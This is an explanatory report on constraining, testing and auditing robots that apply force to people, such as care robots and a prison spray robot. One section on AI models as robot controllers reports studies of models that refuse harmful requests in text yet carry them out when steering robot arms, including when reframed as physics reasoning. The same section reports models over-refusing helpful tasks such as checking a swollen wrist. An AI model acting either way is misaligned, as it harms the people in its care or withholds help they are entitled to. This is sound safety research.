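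Rules that are sensible one at a time can contradict each other. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, write rules in the form "when this happens, do that, unless", and use software to search for contradictions. Two of their sample rules for a home-care robot were:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
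- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

If a user falls, refuses help and the smoke alarm then goes off, the rules both require the robot to call for help and forbid it. The researchers shortened the ban on calling to one minute, which leaves time to call about the fire. More seriously, a second check showed that the rule banned the robot from calling for help when the user was unconscious, because an unconscious person can't agree to a call. The repaired ban applies only if the user is responsive, so the robot now has to be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise a reply. A force rule that treats silence as refusal also needs to be limited to people who are responsive.

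A conflict between two rules can leave a robot unable to act if neither has priority. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a patient withdraws consent to outdoor monitoring while it is under way. The robot must now stop monitoring to respect the patient's consent but must continue to meet its monitoring goal, so the controller gets stuck.

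The half-finished transfer from bed to chair creates the same kind of conflict. One rule requires the robot to let go within half a second of a refusal, while another forbids it to let go until something else supports the person. Yan's software settled clashes between permissions by applying the most restrictive rule, but that doesn't help here, because one rule restricts holding and the other restricts releasing.

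De Sanctis and colleagues rank rules by order: a robot checks each "unless" in turn, and the last one that applies wins. They also allow a deadline with a fallback. In that form, the transfer rule becomes:

> If she refuses, the robot must release her within 0.5 seconds unless it is carrying her weight. If it is carrying her weight, it must lower her to the bed or chair within 20 seconds, or to the floor if it can't do that, and then release her.

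The exception changes only how the robot lets go, since the refusal still ends the transfer.

The limits on the motors also need to be ranked, because several apply to every movement. In *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm meet strict limits first, such as avoiding collisions, and then work down a ranked list, meeting each item only as far as the items above it allowed. In their example, a person moves the arm by a handle. Keeping the handle's normal feel ranks above limiting the arm's energy, and the arm may exceed the energy limit because nobody knows its exact safe value.

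That ranking may suit someone exercising by choice. For a patient who is fighting the robot, it should be reversed, so that supporting her and staying below injury limits come first, yielding to her pushes comes next, and moving smoothly comes last. If the robot can keep her from falling only by gripping her ribs tightly, no ranking will produce a good result, and the mistake was starting the lift with that pad.

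### One yard incident, second by second

The robot in this incident is invented, with equipment like PROTECT's. A prisoner is standing over another man, and the nearest guard is a minute away. Neither man has a record of asthma. The monitor counts something as an attack only if an officer marks it as one and the attacker is within 2 m of the victim.

| Time | What happens | State | What the monitor does |
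|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The robot detects a possible confrontation, and an officer opens the video | Call a human | Keeps the spray locked |
| 5 s | The officer sends for the guard and tells the prisoner to step back to the wall | Speak | Keeps it locked |
| 7 s | The prisoner stays where he is | Wait | Keeps it locked, however long he stays |
| 12 s | He walks over and kicks the robot, and the officer presses the spray button | Call a human | Blocks the command, because nobody is within 2 m of him |
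| 13 s | The robot backs away | Withdraw | Logs the damage without raising the limit |
| 18 s | The officer resumes the encounter | Observe | Keeps the spray locked |
| 22 s | The prisoner runs back and punches the other man in the head | Call a human | Raises the limit to spray when the officer marks the attack at 23 s |
| 23 s | "Stop hitting him or I will spray you" | Speak | Starts the warning clock when the sentence ends at 25 s |
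| 27 s | The punches continue, and the officer presses the button | Wait | Blocks the command, because only 2 seconds have passed |
| 28 s | The time to comply runs out | Call a human | Permits an authorisation |
| 28.3 s | The officer presses again and holds, and the spray reaches both men from 4 m | Act under authorisation | Opens the valve |
| 28.7 s | The prisoner lets go and covers his eyes | Act under authorisation | Starts the half-second clock |
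| 29.1 s | The spray stops after 0.8 seconds | Release | Ends the authorisation |
| 29.2 s | The robot moves back | Withdraw | Locks the spray |
| 31 s | The prisoner stumbles towards the victim, and the officer presses again | Withdraw | Blocks the command, because there is no new attack or warning |
| 65 s | The guard arrives | Withdraw | Keeps the spray locked |

The monitor blocked three presses that an officer under stress might plausibly make, but the victim was punched for 6.7 seconds. The officer took one second to react and two to speak, the warning rule added three, and the last press and the spray's effect took 0.7. An agency could cut the time to comply to one second for blows to the head, which would spare the victim two seconds of punches but give the attacker less chance to obey.

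The lost-link rule has a similar drawback. If the connection had failed at 28.4 seconds, the valve would have closed by 28.9 even if the punches had continued. Without the rule, a robot could keep spraying when nobody can stop it.

The warning rule also has a loophole. If any warning in the last 30 seconds counted, an officer could mention the spray in the first order and have it ready when a fight began. Officers would soon learn to open every conversation with a threat, which is likely to start some of the fights the robot is there to prevent. The signal "warned" should therefore be set only by a warning given after the officer has marked the attack.

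## Testing whether the limits hold

In the yard incident, the monitor blocked three presses of the spray button, but the example assumed that its sensors, clocks and valve all worked. An agency needs evidence that they work before using the robot on a real prisoner. Mathematical proof gives the most certainty, but only about a simplified description of the robot. Simulation, bench tests, staged trials with actors and supervised field trials come progressively closer to real use, but their results also depend more on chance.

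### Proof about a model

In model checking, an engineer lists the monitor's states and the events that move it between them, and a program searches every possible sequence of events for one that breaks a rule. The yard robot's monitor has seven states. If its clocks tick in tenths of a second, the authorisation clock has 51 readings, the warning clock has 301, and the half-second clocks for resistance and the link have 6 each. That makes about 3.9 million combinations of state and clock readings, few enough for an ordinary computer to check.

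The result depends on what the model contains. If it contains only the detector's signal, the monitor passes, because the spray is always off once the signal has been absent for half a second. If the engineer adds a separate variable for what the prisoner is really doing and lets the signal differ from it, the program soon finds a failure in which the prisoner has given up but the detector keeps reporting resistance. The engineer can restore the proof only by assuming that the detector reports the end of resistance promptly, and model checking can't test that assumption because it concerns people and sensors.

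Some rules can be proved without assuming that the detector is correct. For example, an authorisation expires after 5 seconds whatever the detector reports, so a proof of the expiry rule still holds when the detector is wrong. Designers should rely on rules of this kind as much as they can.

A moving arm has too many possible positions to list, so engineers use reachability analysis, which calculates a region containing everywhere something could be in the next moment. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, applied it to a robot arm working beside people at a table. In every control cycle, their software does the following:

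1. It plans one short movement followed by a complete braking manoeuvre.
2. It calculates the regions that the arm and each part of the person's body could occupy until the arm has stopped.
3. If the regions overlap, it checks that the arm's energy would be below an injury limit. For a sharp edge against the chest, the limit is 0.2 joules if the person can move away and 0.02 joules if the arm could clamp them.
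4. If the plan passes, the arm makes the short movement. If it fails, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

The arm therefore always has a checked way to stop, and if it starts in a safe state, it stays safe. In simulations based on the recorded movements of six people, the arm covered 92.6% of the path it would have covered with no safety software, compared with 59.2% for a method that stops the arm before any contact.

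The proof assumes that the software can measure the person's position to within a known error, that no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, and that the person does not move into harmful contact. These assumptions are fair for someone stacking blocks but not for someone fighting. At the point where Thumm and colleagues tested collisions, the arm had an effective mass of about 4.3 kg, so the limit of 1.6 joules for a blunt impact on the chest allows it to move at 0.87 m/s. If a person lunges towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, they meet at 2.47 m/s, with about eight times the permitted energy. This does not contradict the proof, because the person has moved into harmful contact, which the proof assumes will not happen. Like the energy filter described earlier, the method limits only the impact, so the researchers used a separate force sensor to control how hard the arm pressed afterwards.

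### Searching a simulation for failures

A simulation can include late messages, noisy sensors and a person who moves unpredictably. Engineers can also have a program search for the worst combination instead of trying cases at random. The program scores each run by its margin of safety, such as how long before the deadline the robot stopped applying force, and then changes the conditions to shrink that margin. If a longer network delay cuts the margin from 150 to 40 milliseconds, the program tries a longer delay still, or adds a second fault. When the margin falls below zero, the engineers have a failure they can replay and fix.

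Google DeepMind is developing programs that continually try to provoke unsafe behaviour in its robot models, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how the company has also used a video-generating model in place of a hand-built simulator. Generated video could easily show a robot many kinds of struggle, but it does not show how much force is on a person's wrist.

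A search that finds no failures does not yield a failure rate, because the program chose its cases deliberately. A simulated patient also resists only in the ways that somebody programmed. A half-second stopping rule depends on the whole delay from event to action on a real robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists the main safety benchmarks for robots run by AI agents and notes that those for timely responses do not measure that delay.

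### Bench tests with force-measuring dummies

Bench tests use an instrument in place of a person. Thumm and colleagues ran their robot arm into a certified measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They took five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, 100 in all, and none exceeded its limit. They also had the arm strike a weighted pendulum and calculated the energy of the blow from how high the pendulum swung. That energy was also within the limits.

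The researchers set the position of the body part by hand for the measurements with the device. The results therefore show that the arm slows down correctly when it is given the person's position, but not that it can detect that position itself.

A bench test of a hold should record how the force changes over time as well as its peak. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) defines safety by limits over time on the size of the force, how fast it changes and its impulse (force multiplied by duration), with separate limits for fragile areas. A motorised dummy arm could pull against the robot's grip, go slack at a random moment and record how long the pressure lasts. Engineers should repeat the test with a low battery, worn pads and an unplugged sensor.

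Bench tests are also the only practical way to run very large numbers of trials. A machine that opens and closes a spray valve every 10 seconds completes 300,000 cycles in about 35 days.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose each trial has the same chance p of failure, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

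(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that this would allow in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

A manufacturer whose robot completes 300 trials without a failure can claim only that it fails less than 1% of the time. To claim a failure rate below one in 100,000, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, which would take 60 years at 20 staged struggles a day and 250 working days a year. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 trials. The count should restart after a software update that changes how the robot detects resistance or applies force.

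The trials also have to be independent. If ten actors each struggle with the robot 30 times, each actor's results will tend to be similar. If the correlation between results from the same actor is 0.1, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 77, independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 3.9%.

A very low failure rate therefore has to come from combining parts. If the detector misses the end of resistance in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, and the expiry timer fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000, both should fail in fewer than 1 in 10 million. This estimate is valid only if the failures are unrelated, which they would not be if a power fault could freeze the detector and the timer together.

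### Staged trials with actors

Actors can do things that a dummy can't, such as pleading, twisting round or going limp. They can also show testers exactly when they stop resisting, which is hard to determine in a real struggle. Each actor lets go of a hidden switch at that moment, and the testers measure how long the robot takes to release the actor. A signal in the actor's earpiece says when to stop, and it comes at a random time so that the robot's team can't predict it.

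The actors' struggles still don't represent the full range of real ones. The actors are healthy, sober and willing, and they know that somebody will stop the robot if it hurts them. They also tend to stop struggling completely when they are told to through the earpiece. A real prisoner may pause for breath and start again, or give up while still shaking. A patient with dementia may freeze because she is terrified. Testers can't ethically stage some of the most dangerous cases, such as a person fighting for breath under a heavy pad.

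The 3/n bound applies only to struggles like the ones tested. Suppose a robot fails in 0.1% of struggles staged with actors but in 5% of those with people who have a tremor, because it mistakes their shaking for resistance. If such people make up a fifth of real cases, the overall failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the rate in the staged struggles.

More trials with the same actors would not reveal this. It would be better to have nurses, guards and people who have been restrained choose the hard cases, and to report the results for each kind of case separately. For the actors' safety, the hardware should cap the force well below the limit under test, and each actor should have a stop control that bypasses the robot's software.

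### Supervised field trials

Field trials involve real people, but attacks are too rare for a short trial to provide much evidence. If each of the three PROTECT robots in Singapore covered 500 inmates, the 2025 assault rate would produce about three assaults in three months, including any out of the robots' sight. Even if the robots handled all three perfectly, the result would rule out only failure rates above 63%.

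A field trial is better at revealing conditions that nobody thought to test, such as low sun in the camera, a steel door that blocks the radio link, or prisoners who learn where the robot can't see. It can also collect evidence without any robot using force. The agency can run the detector on video of restraints that its staff carry out anyway, and have reviewers who haven't seen the detector's output mark when each person stopped resisting. This would test the detector on real struggles, but not show how people react to a robot's grip.

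### AI models as robot controllers

A monitor should block harmful commands wherever they come from. But if a language model or vision-language model chooses the robot's actions, the agency also needs to know how often that model will choose a harmful one, because the monitor will have to block each one.

#### Refusing in words but not in action

Models that refuse to describe a harmful act often carry it out when they control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five harmful tasks. One was to stab a doll, and the others hid a hazard in an ordinary request, such as putting a pressurised can on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text. When they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused between 18% and 25%, depending on how they sent commands to the robot.

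The researchers then ran 864 trials on a real robot. Models that controlled its grippers' position refused in 18% of 612 trials, and models that set its joint angles refused in 41% of 252. The simulation had predicted 19% and 31%, so it was fairly accurate about the models' decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

Only 12 of the 214 refusals on the real robot came after the task had started, which suggests that the models check for harm at the beginning and seldom again. A patient who accepts a robot's help and then changes her mind would start resisting partway through the task. The study is limited because each task had only one wording and none involved a living person. But the models did no better when the researchers identified the objects for them, so a failure to recognize the objects does not explain the result.

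Milder mishaps are common too. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show Claude Opus 5.5 dropping a phone into water and GPT-6 Astra carrying a cup of milk over a power strip. They added three checkpoints to the robots' software, which reduced harm with all six models they tested, in simulation and on physical robots. This result supports enforcing limits outside the model. But the checkpoints share one safety policy with the planner, so a hazard missing from the policy could get past all of them.

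#### When safeguards also block help

Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, asked three models to choose forces for a robot touching a person. Some requests were violent, such as breaking a wrist, and others were helpful, such as setting a dislocated wrist or massaging a neck. Asking the models to reason about the physics of a task was enough to weaken their usual refusals. The researchers then added a version of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which told the models not to injure a human or allow one to come to harm. The models planned a push or twist in 1,800 queries and chose a grip in another 360.

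| Task | Added rule | Harmful requests that produced force | Helpful requests that produced force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push or twist | No | 53% | 50% |
| Push or twist | Yes | 19% | 38% |
| Grip | No | 67% | 91% |
| Grip | Yes | 2% | 45% |

With the rule in place, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused every helpful grip, including a light one to check a swollen wrist for fractures. The models tested are now old, no robot touched anyone, and the study recorded whether a model produced a force, not whether that force was appropriate. The trade-off is still plausible, because the same grip can help or hurt depending on why the robot uses it, and a single sentence about harm doesn't distinguish the two cases. A care robot will do better with specific limits on force and a duty to release people who object.

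In a larger study, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) found that the trade-off is not inevitable. They gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, including pushing a patient out of bed and standing in a nurse's way. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases, with individual rates from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights. Training on medical text made no significant difference.

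Each harmful instruction had a harmless counterpart, and the models refused 11.9% of these harmless requests on average. Across all 72 models, the safer ones did not refuse more of them, but within the Claude and Gemini families they did. Developers may therefore have to trade safety against unnecessary refusals when they adjust a model that is already fairly safe. A general reminder to behave responsibly reduced the violation rate of the 17 worst models only from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also made one small medical model refuse 96.3% of harmless requests, up from 7.0%.

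Nakao and Takemoto tested written plans, which another language model scored. Their set has 30 instructions about physical abuse. Even if those were a random sample of real abusive commands, 30 refusals out of 30 would show only that a model fails less than about 10% of the time.

Azeem and colleagues, whose security-patrol test produced discriminatory risk ratings, applied a stricter standard. They asked older models whether tasks such as taking away someone's mobility aid were acceptable, and treated a system as unsafe if it approved even one harmful task. Every model failed. Their standard suits robot force because one wrongful approval is enough to show a fault, even in a system that has refused many other harmful tasks.

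#### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models understand physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, which has 500,000 situations based on hospital injury reports and images of real scenes. The best "alignment rate" was 84.3%.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version with human-labelled questions about 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images. The three strongest models identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. With video, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 percentage points lower and GPT-5 40 points lower. In the image test, models had to point to objects that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a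 maximum load. They broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

The video test also measured how well models could identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second in 56% of videos. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that this newer model finds key moments in videos of robot tasks with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Because the tests differ, these figures don't show that timing has become worse. Both errors are too large for a rule that requires a robot to stop within half a second, so touch sensors should trigger the release.

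The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists the four abilities it covers: refusing tasks that break operating limits, triggering protective stops, keeping the movement model away from tasks it can't do, and asking people for help when something is unclear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the new model is better at noticing people nearby and stopping the robot safely. That helps avoid collisions, but a care robot is already touching the person who objects.

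Google does not present these results as permission to use the models around patients. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as a research feature and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including in healthcare. *ARC* (2026), which proposes its own certification scheme, adds that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not determine what a given robot may do at a given site. None of these studies tested whether a model makes a robot let go when the person it is holding pushes back.

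### Testing the operator

The officer who authorises force is part of the system and needs testing too, with the same screen, network and length of shift as in real use.

Testers should add delays of different lengths and find the one at which officers begin to stop the spray too late. Suppose the video arrives 0.4 seconds late, the officer takes 0.7 seconds to react, and the signal to stop takes another 0.1 seconds. The signal then reaches the robot 1.2 seconds after the prisoner gives up. Because a burst is limited to one second, the timer ends it before the officer can, so only the timer protects the prisoner. Testers should also freeze the video while the controls still work, because an officer may not realize that the prisoner looks still only because the video has frozen.

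Testers can show officers recorded struggles at full quality and again with glare, darkness or a blocked view, and ask each time whether the person is still resisting. Repeating some clips days later shows whether an officer gives the same answer twice. If answers become unreliable below a certain picture quality, the monitor should lock the spray whenever the video falls below it.

**Approval by habit.** Airport X-ray scanners occasionally show security staff false images of weapons, to keep them alert and measure how many they miss. Testers could do the same with robot operators, using scenes in which the spray unlocks but nobody should use it, such as two friends wrestling. The scenes should be rare and come late in a shift as well as early, because a half-hour test with constant action would not reproduce the boredom that leads to habit. If an operator sees 60 such scenes and never presses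 the button, the 3/n rule puts the rate of wrongful presses below 5%. Testers must disconnect the spray during these scenes, and a colleague must watch the real yard.

The test should also compare officers who see the software's label with officers who don't. If the label sways them as the robot swayed people in the simulated drone mission, the agency can't count their approval as an independent check.

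### A safety case for letting go

A safety case is a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim about safety. It breaks the claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each, and states its assumptions and the facts that would prove them wrong. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have long used safety cases.

Suppose an agency goes beyond the limits suggested earlier and lets a prison robot hold an attacker's forearm. The manufacturer claims that "this robot never holds a person who has stopped resisting". No robot can react instantly, so the claim needs a time limit for letting go. A limit of one second could allow 0.2 seconds to detect that the attacker has stopped resisting, 0.5 to confirm it and 0.3 to open the grip.

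| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reports the end of resistance within 0.2 seconds | 300 clean staged struggles, each with a different actor; video of real restraints by staff | Real prisoners who shake, freeze or go limp |
| The monitor orders release after 0.5 seconds without reported resistance | Model checking | The program on the robot differs from the model |
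| The grip opens within 0.3 seconds of the order | 300,000 bench cycles, including power failures | Worn parts, or a sleeve caught in the grip |
| No other software can close the grip again | Inspection of wiring and code; attempts by outside testers | A later update |
| If the detector fails, the hold ends when its 5-second authorisation expires | Model checking; bench tests of the timer; operator tests | An officer who renews the hold out of habit |

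The argument depends on the evidence for the detector. The evidence from the 300 actors supports a failure rate below 1%, but only for struggles like theirs, so it does not justify "never". The manufacturer could honestly claim that the robot lets go within a second in at least 99 of 100 such struggles, and that a missed release lasts about 5 seconds unless an officer authorises another hold. A prison can decide whether that is acceptable, but it should first pay somebody outside the company to look for events missing from the last column, such as a prisoner fainting while the robot is holding him up.

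### When to end a trial

The agency should write down the conditions for ending a trial before it begins, because managers who have paid for a robot will find reasons to continue. It should also name a person outside the project who can end it. Any one of these events should be enough:

- The robot holds, presses or sprays someone more than one second after video shows that they stopped resisting.
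- It uses any force without a live authorisation, even if nobody is hurt.
- Someone has trouble breathing during a hold, or needs hospital treatment because of the robot.
- The record of a use of force is missing or altered.
- Officers wrongly press the button in more than 5% of the test scenes.
- The detector raises false alarms at least twice as often for one group as for another, with enough cases to make chance an unlikely explanation.
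- The agency removes guards on whom the safety case relies.

A single wrongful hold is a low threshold for stopping, but it is consistent with the statistics. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, so the results no longer support the claim that justified the trial. Once investigators have found the cause and engineers have fixed it, the robot can start again on the bench with the count at zero.

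The trial should also end on its planned date. An agency that keeps extending it until the figures look good will eventually get good figures by luck. If nobody resisted the robot during the trial, the agency should report that the limits on force went untested.

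## What must happen after force is used

In the yard incident, the spray stopped after 0.8 seconds and a guard arrived 36 seconds later. By then two men had irritant in their eyes, one of them had also been punched repeatedly, and the robot's memory held the most detailed record of the incident. Under the UN's Basic Principles, officers who use force must get medical help to people as early as possible, notify their relatives or close friends, and report promptly to superiors if anyone is injured. When a robot has used the force, staff also have to preserve it as evidence and decide when to use it again.

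### The steps in order

1. **Stop.** The operator ends the authorisation and the monitor locks the spray. The robot moves back but keeps its camera on both men until the guard takes over, because one of them may stop breathing properly.
2. **Check.** The guard checks each man's breathing first, then looks for injuries from the punches or a fall. The attacker gets the same check as the victim.
3. **Treat.** Both men need fresh air, water to rinse their eyes, and clean clothes. They should sit upright and never lie face down. Anyone who wheezes or has asthma sees a clinician at once. The robot can do none of this, so an agency should not permit spray unless a trained person with water can arrive within a minute or two.
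4. **Preserve.** Staff copy the record before anyone restarts or updates the robot. They also weigh the spray canister, since the weight it has lost is an independent check on the logged 0.8 seconds.
5. **Tell.** Someone explains to each man what the robot did, who authorised it and how to complain. Relatives hear the same day if anyone is badly hurt.
6. **Report.** The officer writes down what they saw and why they acted before watching the recording, and can add to the statement afterwards. Otherwise the video may replace the officer's memory of what they knew at the time.
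7. **Review.** A person outside the officer's chain of command compares the statement, the record and the two men's accounts.
8. **Decide on return.** Someone who does not run the yard decides whether the robot goes back. If the cause may be in the software, every robot with that version loses its spray until engineers have fixed the fault.

The same steps are needed after a care robot uses force, even if it did nothing wrong. If a woman shouts "Get off!" halfway through a transfer, the robot is restraining her as it lowers her, so the carer should record the restraint and check her skin, ribs and hips. Bruises can take a day to appear, and a person with dementia may not report pain, so a nurse should check her again the next day. If she has the mental capacity to decide, she chooses whether her family is told.

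### A record that can rebuild the decision

A reviewer has to establish what happened, what the officer could see of it, and which rules the robot was applying.

| What to keep | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| The robot's video and audio, and a copy of what reached the operator's screen | What happened, and how much of it the officer could see |
| The software's estimate of resistance at each moment, and any label a human entered | Whether the software or the officer misjudged the person |
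| The words, time and loudness of each warning | Whether the person could hear it and had time to obey |
| The operator's name and every press of the button, including blocked ones | Who authorised which action, and when |
| Force on each pad or joint, length of each burst, distance and sound level | How much force the person received |
| Software version, force limits and settings | Which rules applied, and which other robots share them |
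| Clock errors, video delay, battery level and sensor faults | Whether the rest of the record is reliable |

Blocked presses matter, but a log of force alone would omit them. In the yard incident, the officer tried to spray a man for kicking the robot, and a supervisor should know that even though no spray came out.

The clocks have to agree closely. The officer's warning ended 3.3 seconds before the spray began, just over the three-second minimum. If the microphone's clock ran one second ahead of the valve's, the record would show 2.3 seconds, and a permitted burst would look like a violation. Storage limits don't justify coarse data, because a robot with 40 sensor channels, each giving a four-byte reading 100 times a second, produces about 58 MB an hour, far less than its video does.

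The agency under review usually holds the record, so the record needs protection against editing. One method is to store a hash with each entry, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, the hashes from that entry onward no longer match. Someone who controls the whole system could recalculate them all, so the robot should also send the latest hash to an outside body every few minutes.

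The FBI's national collection on police use of force covers only deaths, serious injuries and shootings, so it would not include a burst of spray that left two men with sore eyes. Agencies join it voluntarily. Police in England and Wales record far more, including minor force, the reason for using force and the person's perceived ethnicity. Both systems depend mainly on what officers write afterwards.

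Hospital rules require more detail about alternatives and outcomes. American hospitals must document the patient's behaviour, the milder measures that staff tried, and how the patient responded to restraint. England's Mental Health Units (Use of Force) Act requires units to record the type and duration of force, any efforts to avoid it and the names of the staff involved, and to keep the record for three years. A robot's log could record how long the force lasted to a tenth of a second, but a nurse would still have to explain why waiting would not have worked.

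American hospitals must also report a death to the federal government by the end of the next business day if the patient died during restraint or within 24 hours afterwards, or within a week if restraint may reasonably have contributed. A narrow exception lets hospitals record deaths involving soft wrist restraints in an internal log instead. Agencies that use robots should copy the 24-hour and one-week windows, because they cover deaths that nobody connected with the restraint at first.

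### The Policing Project's ten provisions

The Policing Project, which opposes armed police robots, has drafted accountability provisions for police robots of any kind.

| Subject | What regulation should require |
|---|---|
| Authorised uses | Lawmakers define permitted uses in detail; police do not choose them |
| Data | Limits on what robots collect, how long police keep it and which analytics they run |
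| Each deployment | Police disclose the use, the incident, the data collected and the outcome |
| Patrol locations | Police announce them in advance, with reasons, unless they document a strong case for secrecy |
| Human decisions | Operators control where a robot goes and how it deals with people, and the system logs their commands |
| Conversation | Human operators do the talking, and give their name and agency at the start |
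| Audits | Officials such as inspectors general check compliance routinely |
| Safety tests | Independent testing against minimum physical standards; vendors supply data to support their claims |
| Clawback | Vendors can disable or take back robots that police misuse |
| Enforcement | Victims can sue, or an independent body can order redress |

These provisions would make it hard for a police department to use a robot quietly, but they don't cover force well enough. The details for each deployment include "any enforcement action" but not injuries, warnings or the software version. Clawback also needs a safeguard, because a vendor could remotely switch off a robot while it is holding somebody. The command should take effect only after the robot has safely withdrawn. Outside audits are more dependable than clawback, because vendors have a commercial reason not to disable a customer's robots.

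Different people should see different data. The person who experienced the force, or their family after a death, should get the full record without having to sue for it. Clinicians need to know at once which irritant the robot used and for how long. The manufacturer needs the sensor readings but seldom needs to see faces. Isaacs and colleagues propose releasing police video of force to the public. They also propose that robots record whole deployments and that the video be deleted after a set period unless it relates to an investigation. That approach works on a street, but a care home should never publish video of a resident being washed. An inspector may still need to watch it.

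The Policing Project would also bar police from using data for unauthorised purposes. A prison should therefore not add the robot's estimate of a prisoner's resistance to his risk score, where a false alarm could affect his parole.

### The Cologne robot

Someone always built, configured or directed the robot, and a case in Germany shows how investigators look for that person. On the night of 10 to 11 October 2026, a humanoid about 1.2 m tall allegedly approached a 16-year-old girl from behind outside a fast-food restaurant in Cologne and touched her sexually. Police seized the robot and two phones from the boot of a car, according to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026). The suspects, the robot's presumed owner, aged 16, and a companion, aged 19, were said to have streamed the incident online. Neither faced charges in mid-October. The alleged touching was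 not force as defined here, because it was not meant to make her do anything, but it raises the same question of responsibility.

Investigators were trying to find out whether someone had controlled the robot's movements live or programmed them beforehand. In Walsroder Zeitung's *Sexuelle Belästigung durch Roboter?* (2026), the law professor Frauke Rostalski explains that one suspect has said the robot walked into the girl by accident, while the girl says the touching was deliberate. Rostalski considers insult and sexual harassment the most likely offences if the girl's account is right.

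Both offences require intent under German law. A person who steered the robot into her would have intended the contact as much as someone who used his own hand. A person who started a prepared routine behind her would still have made the decision himself, only a few seconds earlier. If the contact was an accident, neither offence would apply, though the owner might still owe compensation for carelessness.

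Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ermittlungen in Köln* (2026) reports that several videos of the incident exist and that police have their own recordings. Video can show how the robot moved, but often not who made it move. A log of commands could show that, if the robot or the phones kept one. Euronews' *Kölner Roboter-Fall* (2026) reports that criminal lawyers and ethicists who discussed the case agreed that the machine was not to blame.

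### Suing over force in the United States

An American who suffers excessive force can sue under Section 1983, a federal law that covers anyone who violates constitutional rights while exercising state authority. A robot cannot be a defendant, so the claim is against the officer who used it. For an arrest or a stop, the claimant must show a "seizure". The Supreme Court held in Brower v. County of Inyo (1989) that a seizure occurs only if someone intentionally applied the means that stopped the person. Deliberately pinning a suspect with a robot would qualify, but a patrol robot swerving into a bystander probably would not. The bystander would then have an ordinary negligence claim under state law.

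A court's decision is harder to predict if an officer told a robot to follow a man and the robot grabbed him. The officer could argue that nobody intended the grab. Requiring a named human to authorise each use of force helps the injured person as well as the agency, because it identifies whose intention counts.

Even a strong claim can fail on qualified immunity, because courts usually want an earlier case with nearly identical facts, and few cases involve robots. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of a man who was sitting with his arms raised when a police dog injured him. An earlier decision had barred police from releasing a dog on a suspect who was lying down, but the court found the facts of that case too different to help him.

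Cities do not have this immunity, but they are liable only when their own policy or custom caused the violation. An employee's misconduct alone is not enough. A robot might make the claimant's case easier, because if its approved settings permit spray against passive resistance, it is applying the policy when it sprays, whereas an officer who sprays too soon may have ignored the policy.

Isaacs and colleagues suggest dividing liability according to how the harm came about:

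| What happened | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The robot worked, and police used it wrongly | Police; also the vendor if the misuse was foreseeable and a lockout would have prevented it |
| Police gave it a proper task, and it malfunctioned | Usually the vendor; also police if the task or place was unsuitable |
| It completed a proper task in an unexpected, harmful way | Perhaps both |

They would make police more liable as a robot becomes more autonomous, the reverse of the usual approach to self-driving cars. They argue that driving mostly requires judging positions and distances, which machines do well, while policing requires judging people's intentions, and in 2023 they saw no evidence that robots did this better than police. The rule would give police a reason to supervise robots closely. It could also discourage them from automating simple safety features, such as stopping before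 a collision, so it should apply only to decisions about people.

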